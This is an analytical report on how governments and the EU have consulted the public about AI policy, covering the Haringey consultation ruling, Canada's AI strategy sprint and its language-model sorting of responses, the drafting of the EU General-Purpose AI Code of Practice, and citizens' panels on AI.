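The UK Supreme Court's press summary of *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014) describes how the council consulted residents on cutting council tax relief. Until April 2013, central government reimbursed councils in full for the relief they gave to poorer residents. It then cut the payment to 90% of the previous year's sum and left each council to design its own scheme. Haringey proposed to cover the shortfall by reducing relief by 18% to 22% for everyone who received it except pensioners. In its consultation document, the council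 presented this as a consequence of the funding cut and asked residents how to share out the reduction. It didn't mention that it could instead raise council tax, spend less on services or use its reserves. Of 1,287 responses, only about 20 referred to any other way of finding the money.

The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the consultation was unlawful. Lord Wilson found it unfair, while Lord Reed relied on the statute's purpose of letting the public take part in the decision. Both concluded that Haringey should have outlined the realistic alternatives and explained why it preferred its own plan. Without that information, residents could comment on how to distribute the cut but had no real opportunity to question whether to make it.

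The legal requirements for consultation vary from case to case, as Lord Wilson and Lord Reed explained in passages that Legal Action Group reproduces. Members of the public may need more detail than another public authority would. An authority can put forward a preferred option, provided it makes clear what the others are. In 2002, a court found that the government had acted unlawfully by consulting on airport expansion in south-east England without including Gatwick, but in 2011 a court did not require information about alternatives in a consultation on closing a particular courthouse. Lord Reed added that consultation documents should be clear and not unduly long. An authority doesn't have to publish every response or all the advice it has received.

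A new development does not always require more consultation. Five weeks before Haringey's consultation ended, central government announced a transitional grant that councils could apply for. The UK Supreme Court held that Haringey had not acted unlawfully by failing to consult on the grant.

### What a court can order, and against whom

A court can quash a decision, as in Brent, so the authority has to decide again. It can also declare a consultation unlawful or order a new one. Michelle Moseley, who had paid no council tax before the change and then had to pay 19.8% of the full amount, won only a declaration because the UK Supreme Court considered a fresh consultation disproportionate. By then the scheme had been running for a year and a half. It affected more than 36,000 people, according to *Supreme Court gives judgment in landmark consultation case* (2014), a note from Monckton Chambers,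 the barristers' chambers that represented her. The ruling clarified the law for future consultations but came too late to give those people another say. According to OUPblog, public bodies still have wide discretion over how and whom they consult.

Like the duties to consult, the Gunning principles bind only public authorities. If OpenAI asked the public about a planned release and ignored the answers, nobody could get a court to quash the release because the consultation was unfair. The OECD's guidelines are not legally binding on companies either.

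According to Legal Action Group, Lord Reed accepted that a public authority's promise to consult, or its established practice of consulting, can create a legal duty. A minister who announces that the public will have a say on AI safety thresholds may therefore have created a duty that a court will enforce. Under these principles, a developer's chief executive would not create such a duty by making the same announcement.

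### Seven conditions

The guidelines and the case law can be condensed into seven conditions, each with a question that an outsider could try to answer.

| Condition | Test | OECD guidelines | Gunning principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision is still open | Could the organiser still choose a different option? | Yes | Yes |
| The organiser has power over it | Can the organiser itself change what it is asking about? | Yes | Assumed |
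| The information is intelligible and sufficient | Can a non-specialist find out what the proposal is, the reasons for it and the realistic alternatives? | Yes | Yes |
| There is enough time | Can people study the material and respond, and can the organiser consider the responses before it decides? | Yes | Yes |
| The organiser reaches those affected | Do participants include people who will bear the consequences but rarely respond? | Yes | Only in part |
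| The organiser gives a reasoned reply | Does it publish what people said, what it accepted or rejected, and why? | Yes | No, only conscientious consideration |
| There is money and staff to do all this | Does the organiser have a budget and people to run the exercise, read the responses and reply? | Yes | No |

The reasoned reply is the most important addition to the legal tests. A court can ask whether an authority conscientiously considered the responses, but most participants will never go to court, and a published reply lets them judge this for themselves.

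An organiser can often fix poor information, a short deadline or weak outreach by spending more money or postponing the decision. If the organiser has already decided, or has no power over the matter, more money or time won't help. It should tell the public what is happening rather than ask for views it can't use.

Haringey met some of the conditions, since it had the power to decide and had not yet adopted its scheme. But by leaving out the alternatives, it treated the most important choice as closed when it was still legally open. The seven conditions also point to a possible weakness that was not the basis for the ruling. The council received roughly one response for every 28 people the scheme affected, and that count alone doesn't show whether the people with most to lose replied.

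Keeping a decision open while giving people enough information can be difficult. A council that asks early whether to reorganise its schools can't yet tell parents which ones might close. By the time it can, officials may have become attached to the plan. The courts allow a council to consult on a specific proposal as long as people can see the other options. This works only if the council is prepared to drop its proposal.

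## What happened when governments asked the public about AI?

The British government dropped a preferred proposal after consulting on AI. Between December 2024 and February 2025 it asked how copyright law should treat companies that train AI models on books, music and pictures. It set out four options and said it preferred to let developers use published work unless the owner had opted out. The government received more than 11,500 responses. According to its progress statement of December 2025, 88% of online survey respondents wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 3% supported the preferred option. In March 2026 ministers reported that they no longer had a preferred option.

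The exercise did well on two of the conditions English judges care about most, because respondents could see the alternatives and the government was willing to change its mind. The responses were not the only pressure on the government. Musicians and writers campaigned against the plan, and the House of Lords voted several times to amend a data bill over the same issue. The percentages also don't measure public opinion, because people who live off their copyright had the strongest reason to answer. Fifteen months after the consultation opened, these copyright holders had stopped one rule but had not yet secured another.

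South Africa's draft AI policy failed in a more basic way. The government withdrew it in April 2026 because it cited references that did not exist. Readers could not have used those references to check the evidence behind a proposal, and would have been misled if they had trusted them.

### Australia, the United States and Colombia

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three earlier open calls for public comment. Australia's industry department asked in 2023 how the government should support responsible AI. In early 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about open model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone can run or alter a model whose weights are published. Colombia's science ministry asked for comments on a draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI.

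Aaronson and Moreno chose these countries partly because all three governments published the comments they received. For each case, they listed everyone who had responded and sorted them by how they described themselves. They also asked how and when the government approached the public, what material it provided, whether it tried to reach a broad cross-section, who took part, and whether it showed that it had used the comments.

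| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Written responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of the 447 published) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |
| Material provided | Discussion paper and related documents | Background notes, nine questions and 52 sub-questions | Draft roadmap, not attached to the call |
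| What followed | Interim response after five months | Report to the White House in July 2024 | Final roadmap after six days |

Colombia's exercise was the weakest. The ministry released its draft two days before the call opened, and one respondent complained that the draft was hard to find. The ministry posted the call on social media five days before the deadline. The final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content. When Aaronson and Moreno asked what had happened to the comments, the ministry replied that its technical team had carefully analysed them and incorporated the relevant ones. Outsiders can't check this because the ministry didn't mark any changes in the final text, although six days is long enough to read 73 responses.

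The NTIA gave people more material to respond to, perhaps too much. Most respondents answered only a few of its questions, and some seemed confused by their number and detail. On 21 March 2024, six days before the consultation closed, the agency's head, Alan Davidson, said in a speech that the agency had "listened to concerns" raised in it. Aaronson and Moreno found that the agency's final report did not show how the comments had influenced it.

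Australia made the most effort. Besides inviting written submissions, it held a virtual town hall and eleven roundtables, which together had more participants (549) than there were submissions. The government didn't publish who attended. While the consultation was open, a public inquiry reported on "Robodebt", an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded welfare repayments, and this may have made people more willing to respond. In its interim response, the government matched concerns to planned measures and cited particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual. It also set up a temporary expert group, which ran until September 2024, to design safeguards.

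Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless put all three countries at the same point on the IAP2 Spectrum. They added two levels, "acknowledge" and "responsive", between Consult and Involve. They judged that each government had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none had been responsive, because none really changed its policy as a result.

Australia broadly kept IAP2's promise at the Consult level, which includes telling the public how their feedback influenced the decision. Based on Aaronson and Moreno's evidence, the United States and Colombia did not keep it.

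The paper also criticises the three governments because less than 1% of each population responded. In the United States, 1% would have meant more than three million comments on model weights. No technical consultation attracts that many, and a well-run citizens' panel of 100 people would also fall short of 1%. The make-up of the respondents is better evidence than their number. Only one of Colombia's 73 respondents was classed as an individual, and three came from civil society organisations.

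### Canada's 30-day sprint

Aaronson and Moreno named Canada as a government that, for privacy reasons, does not publish the comments it receives. Canada's next big consultation on AI was more open. From 1 to 31 October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry ministry, ran what it called a national sprint to prepare a new AI strategy. It published the results in February 2026 as *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) in English and *Mobilisation au sujet de la prochaine stratégie du Canada en matière d’IA* (2026) in French. More than 11,300 people and organisations took part, the most in the ministry's history. They gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions, an average of fewer than six answers each.

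Three of the 26 questions were about safe AI and public trust, and three more were about security. Most of the rest were about research, skills, infrastructure and the growth of Canadian AI companies. They covered how Canada should speed up AI use and build large AI firms, not whether it should. One read, "What supports would make our champions own the podium?" Respondents who thought the country was moving too fast could say so only by rejecting the question's premise.

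About 83% of respondents answered as individuals, but most skipped the questions about themselves, so little is known about who they were. Of the 1,860 who named a sector, 35% worked in information technology or cybersecurity. ISED's web summary, *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, repeats the 35% figure without mentioning that only about a sixth of respondents named a sector. Among the 3,146 who gave an age group, 120 were under 25 and 156 were 65 or older. Only 7.6% of those who gave a location were in Quebec, where more than a fifth of Canadians live.

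The minister for AI, Evan Solomon, also appointed a task force of 28 people from universities, companies, think tanks and non-governmental organisations, who produced 32 reports. Four of the 28 worked on safety and trust. Scassa reports in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the task force at first had no Black member, despite the risk of AI systems discriminating by race. The government added a Black law student after a large group of Black academics complained.

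Civil society organisations and individuals then sent the minister an open letter. They asked for a later deadline and a more representative task force, objected that the survey favoured particular outcomes, and announced a boycott. They then set up a rival People's Consultation on AI, which stayed open until 15 March 2026 and received 65 submissions. This was far fewer than the official consultation's 11,300, although one organisation may represent thousands of members. The boycott probably affected the official results too, since some of the groups most worried about rights did not take part. Scassa points out that ISED's summary mentions none of this.

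The deadline is especially hard to defend in hindsight. ISED had first expected the task force to report within the same month, but its reports came out in February, while the public got no extension. Solomon had meant to publish the strategy by the end of 2025 but published it in June 2026. Because the government took seven months to finish, giving the public a second month would have made little difference to the schedule.

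### How language models sorted the answers

To read 64,600 answers, ISED first used SimpleSurvey, a commercial survey tool that picks out keywords, topics and positive or negative sentiment. It then built a pipeline from four large language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned up the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Human reviewers checked the work at several stages, and outside researchers advised on the method. ISED used the pipeline's output to write its report, sometimes copying it word for word. ISED put the task force's reports through the same process.

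The ministry says the system had "at least a 90% success rate in categorizing responses into specific intents". An intent seems to mean the point a respondent was making, so the figure measures whether answers got the right label, not whether the labels were well chosen or the final summary gave each view its proper weight. Suppose someone wrote, "Fund more AI research, but only if independent auditors can stop dangerous projects." Filing this under research funding could count as a success even though the label leaves out the condition, which may have mattered most to the writer.

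If the figure is accurate and applies to each answer separately, the models could have misfiled as many as 6,460 answers. Random mistakes may not affect the main themes much, but it matters a great deal if the models mostly misread unusual answers, because those are already the ones a summary is most likely to lose. According to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, ISED hasn't explained how it decided what counted as a success or which prompts it gave the models.

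The four companies whose models sorted the answers all have a stake in how strictly Canada regulates AI, and Cohere's chief AI officer sat on the task force. This doesn't show that the sorting was biased, but ISED called its reporting "unbiased" without publishing a test of that claim. It could have run one cheaply by having people code a few hundred randomly chosen answers without seeing the models' labels.

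The ministry published the raw answers, so others could analyze them. The official summary didn't say how many people held each view, so BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, counted keywords. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. By narrower topic, economic growth came up in 35%, ethical harms in 32%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%.

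Counting words is a crude method. It treats "privacy" as a sign of concern whatever the respondent thought about it, and "environment" can mean the climate or, as in one of ISED's questions, the conditions for doing business. Several of the most common words, such as "industry", "talent" and "investment", were also in the questions. Still, respondents talked about harm almost as much as about economic gain, which is informative because the questions emphasised growth so heavily. The official summary reports that respondents were divided, but omits how close the two counts were.

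In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist instead ran the task force's 32 reports through two AI services, ChatGPT and Perplexity, and compared the results with ISED's summary. The experts had warned that Canada was too slow to turn research into products, and some thought government grants sheltered companies from competition. Some wanted regulation quickly, while others feared that broad rules would hold back Canadian firms and cover technology the country doesn't control. Geist found that the government had softened the criticism and presented their disagreements as a set of balanced objectives.

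His method has the same weakness as the ministry's, because he compared one machine summary with another. He has some support from Jaxson Khan, a former policy adviser at ISED who read some of the reports himself. According to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, Khan concluded that the experts mostly agreed on the diagnosis but not on what to do about it.

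Scassa found a similar shift within the official report without using software. In its main chapters, respondents call for "meaningful regulation" and for "strict regulation" of generative AI, with penalties for companies that break the rules. The conclusion omits the penalties and emphasizes regulatory clarity, certification standards, audits and AI literacy. She calls this a rather convenient consensus around where the government was probably already heading. She slightly overstates the change, because the conclusion keeps a call for strict liability laws, listed as a security measure. Still, people who read only the conclusion would underestimate how much regulation the respondents wanted.

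### What reached the strategy

In his foreword to ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Solomon claims that the strategy reflects the voices, concerns and ambitions of the people who responded. Following four of their requests can show how far this is true.

Of the public's requests, AI literacy got the strongest response from the government. Respondents wanted a national literacy strategy and AI lessons in schools. The government has promised free training for everyone, including a million students starting college or university, and plans to double its training for schoolteachers to reach more than 3,000. The consultation's influence is hard to judge because the survey asked how to improve AI literacy, not whether to, and BetaKit noted that the official findings echoed much of what Solomon and the prime minister, Mark Carney, had already been advocating.

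After requests for stronger privacy protection, the government also introduced two bills, one on personal data and one that would place duties on social media companies and some chatbot operators, according to ISED's *Government of Canada launches public consultation on AI transparency* (2026). Here too, the consultation may only have confirmed existing plans.

Respondents who asked for clear disclosure of when AI is being used got a commitment to increase transparency. In July 2026, nine months after they had asked, the government opened another consultation on what that commitment should involve. A second round on the details can be reasonable, but there is still no disclosure rule.

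The strategy reflects the request for caution least. ISED reported widespread concern about deploying AI too early and said respondents urged a "cautious, evidence-based approach", but the strategy aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. Respondents also worried that people would come to rely on AI to think for them, but the government intends to give every college and university student access to AI agents. Only the first of the strategy's eleven headline outcomes is mainly about protecting people from harm.

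Solomon calls the strategy "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted" and does not tell the people who urged caution why he disagreed. That is at best a selective reading of the answers, which contained almost as much language about harm as about economic benefit.

### Did the next consultation do better?

The consultation on AI transparency ran from 23 July to 23 September 2026. ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) lists five subjects: identifying AI-generated content, knowing when one is dealing with an AI system, information about what systems can do, tracking serious incidents, and tracking the activity of AI agents. The table compares both Canadian exercises with the seven conditions for a worthwhile consultation.

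| Condition | AI strategy, October 2025 | AI transparency, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is still open | In part: the aims looked settled, the means did not | Apparently, including the choice between law and voluntary measures |
| The organiser has power over it | Mostly: it controls federal spending and can propose laws | Mostly: it can propose laws, but many developers are abroad |
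| The information is sufficient | Poor: broad questions with no options to compare | Better: a discussion paper on five defined subjects |
| There is enough time | No: 31 days | Better: two months, mostly in the summer holidays |
| The organiser reaches those affected | In part: many respondents, but self-selected, and some critics boycotted it | Doubtful: another open call |
| The organiser gives a reasoned reply | In part: it published the answers and a summary, but no reasons for rejecting requests | Promised only in part |
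| There is money and staff | Enough to sort the answers | Unclear: AI tools may again process them |

The biggest improvement is in the questions. On chatbots, for example, the discussion paper asks whether current law and business practice are adequate and, if not, whether the remedy should be regulation, guidance, a code of conduct, technical standards or conditions on government purchasing (Mondaq, *Canada's AI Transparency Consultation*, 2026). A respondent can answer that no new rule is needed, or that only a binding one will do. The strategy's survey rarely allowed such a direct answer. The two-month consultation period also gave small organisations a fairer chance to respond, and at least one digital rights group, OpenMedia (2026), sent in detailed recommendations.

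The ministry has done less to change who it hears from. It invited people to fill in an anonymous online survey or send an email, which again favours those who already follow AI policy. It said in advance that it might use AI tools to process the responses if there were many, which is more open than announcing this afterwards, but it did not say how it would check the tools' work.

ISED has promised to publish a "What We Heard" report, which does not appear to have come out yet. Reporting what the public said is only half of a reasoned reply, which would also explain what the government decided and why. The February 2026 report also set out what the ministry had heard, but people who had asked for caution learned only from the strategy, four months later, that the government had decided otherwise.

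## Did commenting on successive drafts give outsiders influence over the EU's rules for advanced models?

The European Union released three successive drafts of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and invited comments on each, so participants could check whether the next version reflected what they had asked for. Canada, by contrast, asked broad questions before publishing any proposals.

The code sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, which came into force in August 2024. Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. EU product law relies on technical standards to spell out such duties in detail, as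 CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. The code is meant to provide that detail until standards for these models exist.

Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the code, which reduces their paperwork. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance some other way.

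### What the law required

Article 56 of the Act, reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, gives outsiders few rights. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, had to "encourage and facilitate" the drafting and assess the result with the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office "may invite" developers and national authorities to take part, while civil society, industry and academics "may support the process". Likewise, under the Act's preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 116*, the Office "could, where appropriate, consult" civil society organisations.

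The Office and the Board must also aim to ensure that a code takes account of the needs and interests of everyone concerned, including the people AI affects. MediaLaws reads this as a call to involve them, but an authority can consider people's interests without consulting them, so the AI Office's process was much wider than the law required.

### Three rounds of comments

In July 2024 the AI Office opened a written consultation, which received 427 submissions, and invited people to join the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They included AI developers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups and academics. Only eligible stakeholders who had signed up by 25 August could attend, and the chairs later asked this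 group for comments. Unlike Canada's survey, the process was never open to the general public.

The participants joined four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. The AI Office chose 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of the groups, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Only these experts wrote the text. Each working group had about 300 members, who could answer polls, send in questions, fill in a survey or apply for one of ten speaking slots at a meeting.

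| Text | Published | Comments due | Time to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 days |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days, over Christmas and New Year |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | No further round | None |

The first draft drew 354 responses and the second 336. The chairs had three weeks to read the first batch and produce a new draft. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* they admitted that this was too short, and warned that they might not have dealt yet with passages that had not changed. Participants therefore could not tell whether the chairs had rejected a suggestion or not yet considered it.

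Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The first was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before there was a draft for anyone else to read. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a progress page from March 2025, justifies the workshops by calling developers the code's "main addressees". That is a fair reason to ask them whether a particular test is workable. But developers also stand to gain most from weak rules, and the other participants had no comparable access to the people writing the rules.

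### How discrimination dropped off the list

The list of systemic risks was one of the most disputed parts of the code, because it determines what the developers of the most capable models must always check for. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Large-scale discrimination could occur if many employers used the same biased model to screen job applications.

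The second draft made automated research part of the loss-of-control risk, leaving five risks. It kept discrimination but defined it more narrowly, excluding deliberate misuse. It also had a separate list of "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to privacy and other fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, criticises this draft for introducing a two-tier system, although the first draft had already treated such risks as optional. The second was slightly firmer, because signatories had to commit to considering them.

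The larger change came in the third draft, which moved discrimination to the optional list. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German campaign group LobbyControl, developers had to check for it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to a model's most advanced capabilities. Article 19, a free-expression organisation, objected that developers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

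Discrimination did not return to the main list, which in the final code contains four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code recognises fundamental rights as one of five broad areas in which systemic risks can arise, but *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds almost no other reference to those rights in the code's appendix on risk.

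Google and Microsoft had asked for this change. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential papers in which both companies argued, in identical words, that assessing the risk of discrimination should become optional. It concludes that they coordinated their lobbying and that the lobbying succeeded. They probably did coordinate, although both could have copied a trade association's text. It is harder to establish that their lobbying caused the change, because they had sent these papers to member states, not to the experts writing the code.

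The experts could also have had a legal reason. Under the Act, a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software discriminates too. But the Act also names harm to fundamental rights as a systemic risk, so this argument isn't conclusive. Political pressure is another possible cause. A month before the third draft, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". It is reasonable to infer that the companies influenced this provision, but the papers alone don't prove it.

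For some other provisions, the chairs confirmed that comments had led to changes. The first draft would have required a developer's safety report to match the documents the developer used internally to decide on a release. Some respondents objected that this was onerous and could lead legal departments to vet staff research on systemic risks. The chairs dropped the requirement and explained why in a box below the new text. They didn't say there who had objected, but the requirement applied only to developers.

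Developers did not get every change they wanted. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* reports that technology industry bodies called the third draft's external risk assessments "burdensome". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said the third draft made it harder than the second for developers to exempt themselves from independent assessment, but judged the safeguards as a whole "considerably diluted" since the first. *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part, is more positive about how the chairs used feedback and welcomes the external evaluations in the final code.

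### Who had access

In April 2025, before the code was finished, Corporate Europe Observatory published findings based on lobbying papers and interviews, some of them anonymous. Google had complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered developers. This was true, since about 350 of the nearly 400 participating organisations had no access to the developers' workshops. Fifteen of those on the reported invitation list, nearly half, were American companies. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the other participants never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them. The Commission, however, says the AI Office was ensuring transparency about these discussions.

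Civil society groups found the ordinary meetings frustrating. They had to submit questions in advance for others to vote on, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. The meetings had no chat function, so participants responded to speakers with emojis. Sometimes the deadline to request a speaking slot passed before the document under discussion arrived. The third draft came almost a month late and without notice, which was hardest on groups with only one or two people following the process.

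Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. MediaLaws says they never got one, but Corporate Europe Observatory reports that one took place after the third draft. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced plans for such workshops, which fits the second account. According to Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, the organisers told participants that only minor changes were still possible. A workshop in October, when the developers had their first one, could have influenced the basic design of the code.

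The report also raised concerns about the consultants helping the AI Office. Wavestone and Intellera had business ties to large technology companies, directly or through a parent company, and the third consultant, the think tank CEPS, had such companies as paying members. Sources said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the chairs. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could compromise the consultants. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman in June, saying the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns.

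The last stage was the least open. More than three months passed between the final comment deadline and publication, and the code missed its legal deadline of 2 May, but the AI Office did not release a fourth public draft. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) allege that a few leading American companies met privately with the Commission and were the only ones to see the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission and knew the institution well, but this was an opinion piece arguing against the companies. MediaLaws also reports that developers were consulted during those months.

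Many companies thought the code was too strict. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology-industry publication, argued that the third still went beyond the Act. The US government sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). But Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, objected in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft's weaker transparency rules were a problem for smaller organisations.

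EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened the code, according to the newspaper Dawn. The chairs said they had found all the feedback "extremely helpful" and had made substantial changes because of it. In August 2025 the Commission concluded that the code took due account of the interests of affected parties, but MediaLaws points out that the Commission paid little attention in this assessment to how the code was drafted. In these responses, the officials, the chairs and the Commission did not explain why developers could meet the chairs from the beginning while civil society groups could do so only at the end.

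Companies also had bargaining power because the code would have looked like a failure if the leading developers had refused to sign. But the Act allowed the Commission to make an approved code generally valid across the EU, or to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission therefore needed the companies' signatures less than it seemed to think. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, and the code went ahead without it.

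### Promised involvement, delivered consultation

The chairs told participants that their feedback would "help shape the final version" and called the drafts a collaborative effort. Working groups also met in every round, so participants could reasonably expect the Involve level of the IAP2 Spectrum, which means working with people throughout the process.

Most outsiders got something closer to Consult. They could respond to real drafts, and the second draft explained some of the changes, which is more than many governments offer. But they did not help write the text and did not see it again after their last comments. Developers came closer to Involve, because they met the chairs in every round. If Nemitz and Oueslati are right about the final months, a few American companies may have approached Collaborate. The AI Office called the whole process "inclusive and transparent" when it could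 have described these different levels openly.

### Who applies the code in 2026

The companies that signed the code still have a regular role through a taskforce they set up to help apply it consistently, which the AI Office chairs. The taskforce met for the fourth time on 17 July 2026 to discuss safety, systemic risk and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

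Civil society groups are not members of the Signatory Taskforce. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, the taskforce may seek views from third parties and comment on draft guidance, but it does not replace the AI Office's formal public consultations. The AI Office has published the taskforce's rules and list of participants, so outsiders can at least see who belongs.

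How a rule is interpreted can matter as much as how it is worded, particularly when it depends on terms such as "reasonably foreseeable". Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn in *Regulating AI Agents* that wide discretion for developers, combined with industry involvement in setting standards, could weaken the limits on AI agents. The Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the code as appropriate, but Article 56 again lets the Office decide whether to invite anyone from civil society.

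## Have citizens' panels and company-run exercises given the public a real say over AI?

A nurse who belonged to no organisation could not help draft the EU code. Citizens' panels are designed for people like her, because members are chosen by lottery and don't need a lobbyist or a prior interest in AI policy. Several AI companies have also asked ordinary people how their chatbots should behave. Both have gathered thoughtful answers, but none of the best-known exercises has decided whether a developer trains or releases a model.

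### How a citizens' panel works

Most panels use the two-stage lottery that the OECD recommends. People with free weekends and an interest in the subject are more likely to accept an invitation, so those who accept are not typical. The second draw, made from those who accept, corrects for this only on the characteristics the organiser measures, such as age and education. If people who distrust the government throw the letter away, a panel with the right mix of ages will still have too few of them.

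No register of addresses covers the whole world, so the organisers of a global panel have to find members in other ways. The Global Citizens' Assembly held a panel on food and climate in early 2026. Local partner organisations looked for candidates in a set of locations, and the organisers chose 105 members from these candidates, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective*. The campaign group Democracy Without Borders says the selection took account of geography, age, gender and exposure to climate change, and slightly favoured the Global South.

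The members then read briefing papers and hear and question specialists who disagree with each other, usually in small groups with a facilitator who keeps the most confident people from taking over. The global assembly met online for 14 three-hour sessions, in groups arranged by time zone. At the end of a panel, members draft recommendations and normally vote on them, and the organiser delivers the result to whoever commissioned it.

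The organiser still has a lot of control, because it sets the question and usually picks the specialists. Members who hear only from engineers will probably recommend engineering solutions. A small panel also can't measure what the public thinks, because in a panel of 11, one person who changes her mind moves the vote by nine percentage points. It can still show how people reason about a subject.

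### Panels on AI

Three European panels show how differently organisers have used the method.

| Panel | Members and time | Question | Sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, UK, 2023 | 11 people, four days | What should follow from the government's AI Safety Summit? | Connected by Data, a non-profit organisation | Recommendations that no authority had promised to answer |
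| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people, three weekends | What role should AI have in the EU? | The Belgian government, which then chaired the Council of the EU | A report to ministers with nine main messages |
| Citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 people, four days | What would responsible governance of AI require? | The AI centre at EPFL, a university in Lausanne | 20 proposals addressed to policymakers and civil society |

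The British panel met alongside the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments and developers discussed the dangers of frontier AI. Members watched webcasts, went to fringe events and questioned experts who had attended. Their recommendations included an international body for AI in which citizens would sit with governments and experts. Davies, whose employer, Connected by Data, ran the panel, says in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that people with no particular experience of the subject added depth to the summit's discussions. The panel is decent evidence that 11 newcomers can follow a technical debate within four days. It had no influence on the governments' joint declaration, the summit's main product, because they published it on the first day, before the panel had finished.

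Belgium's panel had an official sponsor and much more time, but it also came too late to affect the biggest decision. EU negotiators had agreed the text of the AI Act in December 2023, about two months before the panel's 60 members first met. The panel's messages could still inform how the EU applied the Act or what it did next, but they couldn't change the Act itself.

The Swiss assembly was part of a research project, so no authority had to respond. Its 20 proposals centre on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. The centre also surveyed 734 residents of the region, of whom 57% trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, 42% trusted the Swiss authorities and only 10% trusted technology companies. A university may not be the most neutral body to ask about trust in universities, but this probably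 doesn't explain such a wide gap between universities and companies. Many people may therefore doubt a panel that a developer runs by itself, even if the developer runs it well.

A British exercise on AI in schools had a more direct effect, although its participants were not chosen by lottery. In 2025 the Department for Education commissioned *Generative AI in Education: Have Your Say*, which gave teachers a toolkit for holding discussions in their classrooms. Over six weeks more than 1,000 students took part, including some with additional educational needs, and many stressed that AI should not weaken their relationships with teachers. Davies says the results led to changes in the government's standards for generative AI in schools. Connected by Data worked on this project as well, so the claim comes from an interested party. The exercise could have had this effect because the department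 that commissioned it also wrote the standards.

### A citizens' track at the United Nations

Nobody sets the rules for AI worldwide, which makes it hard to find a sponsor for a global panel. Fortune (2023) published a proposal for a global assembly on AI that would run alongside local ones, and Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) compared five options, including regional panels before each summit and a transnational assembly chosen by lottery. The Global Citizens' Assembly supports a global assembly on AI but has not yet held a full one. Its 2026 assembly is on a different subject and so far serves to demonstrate the method.

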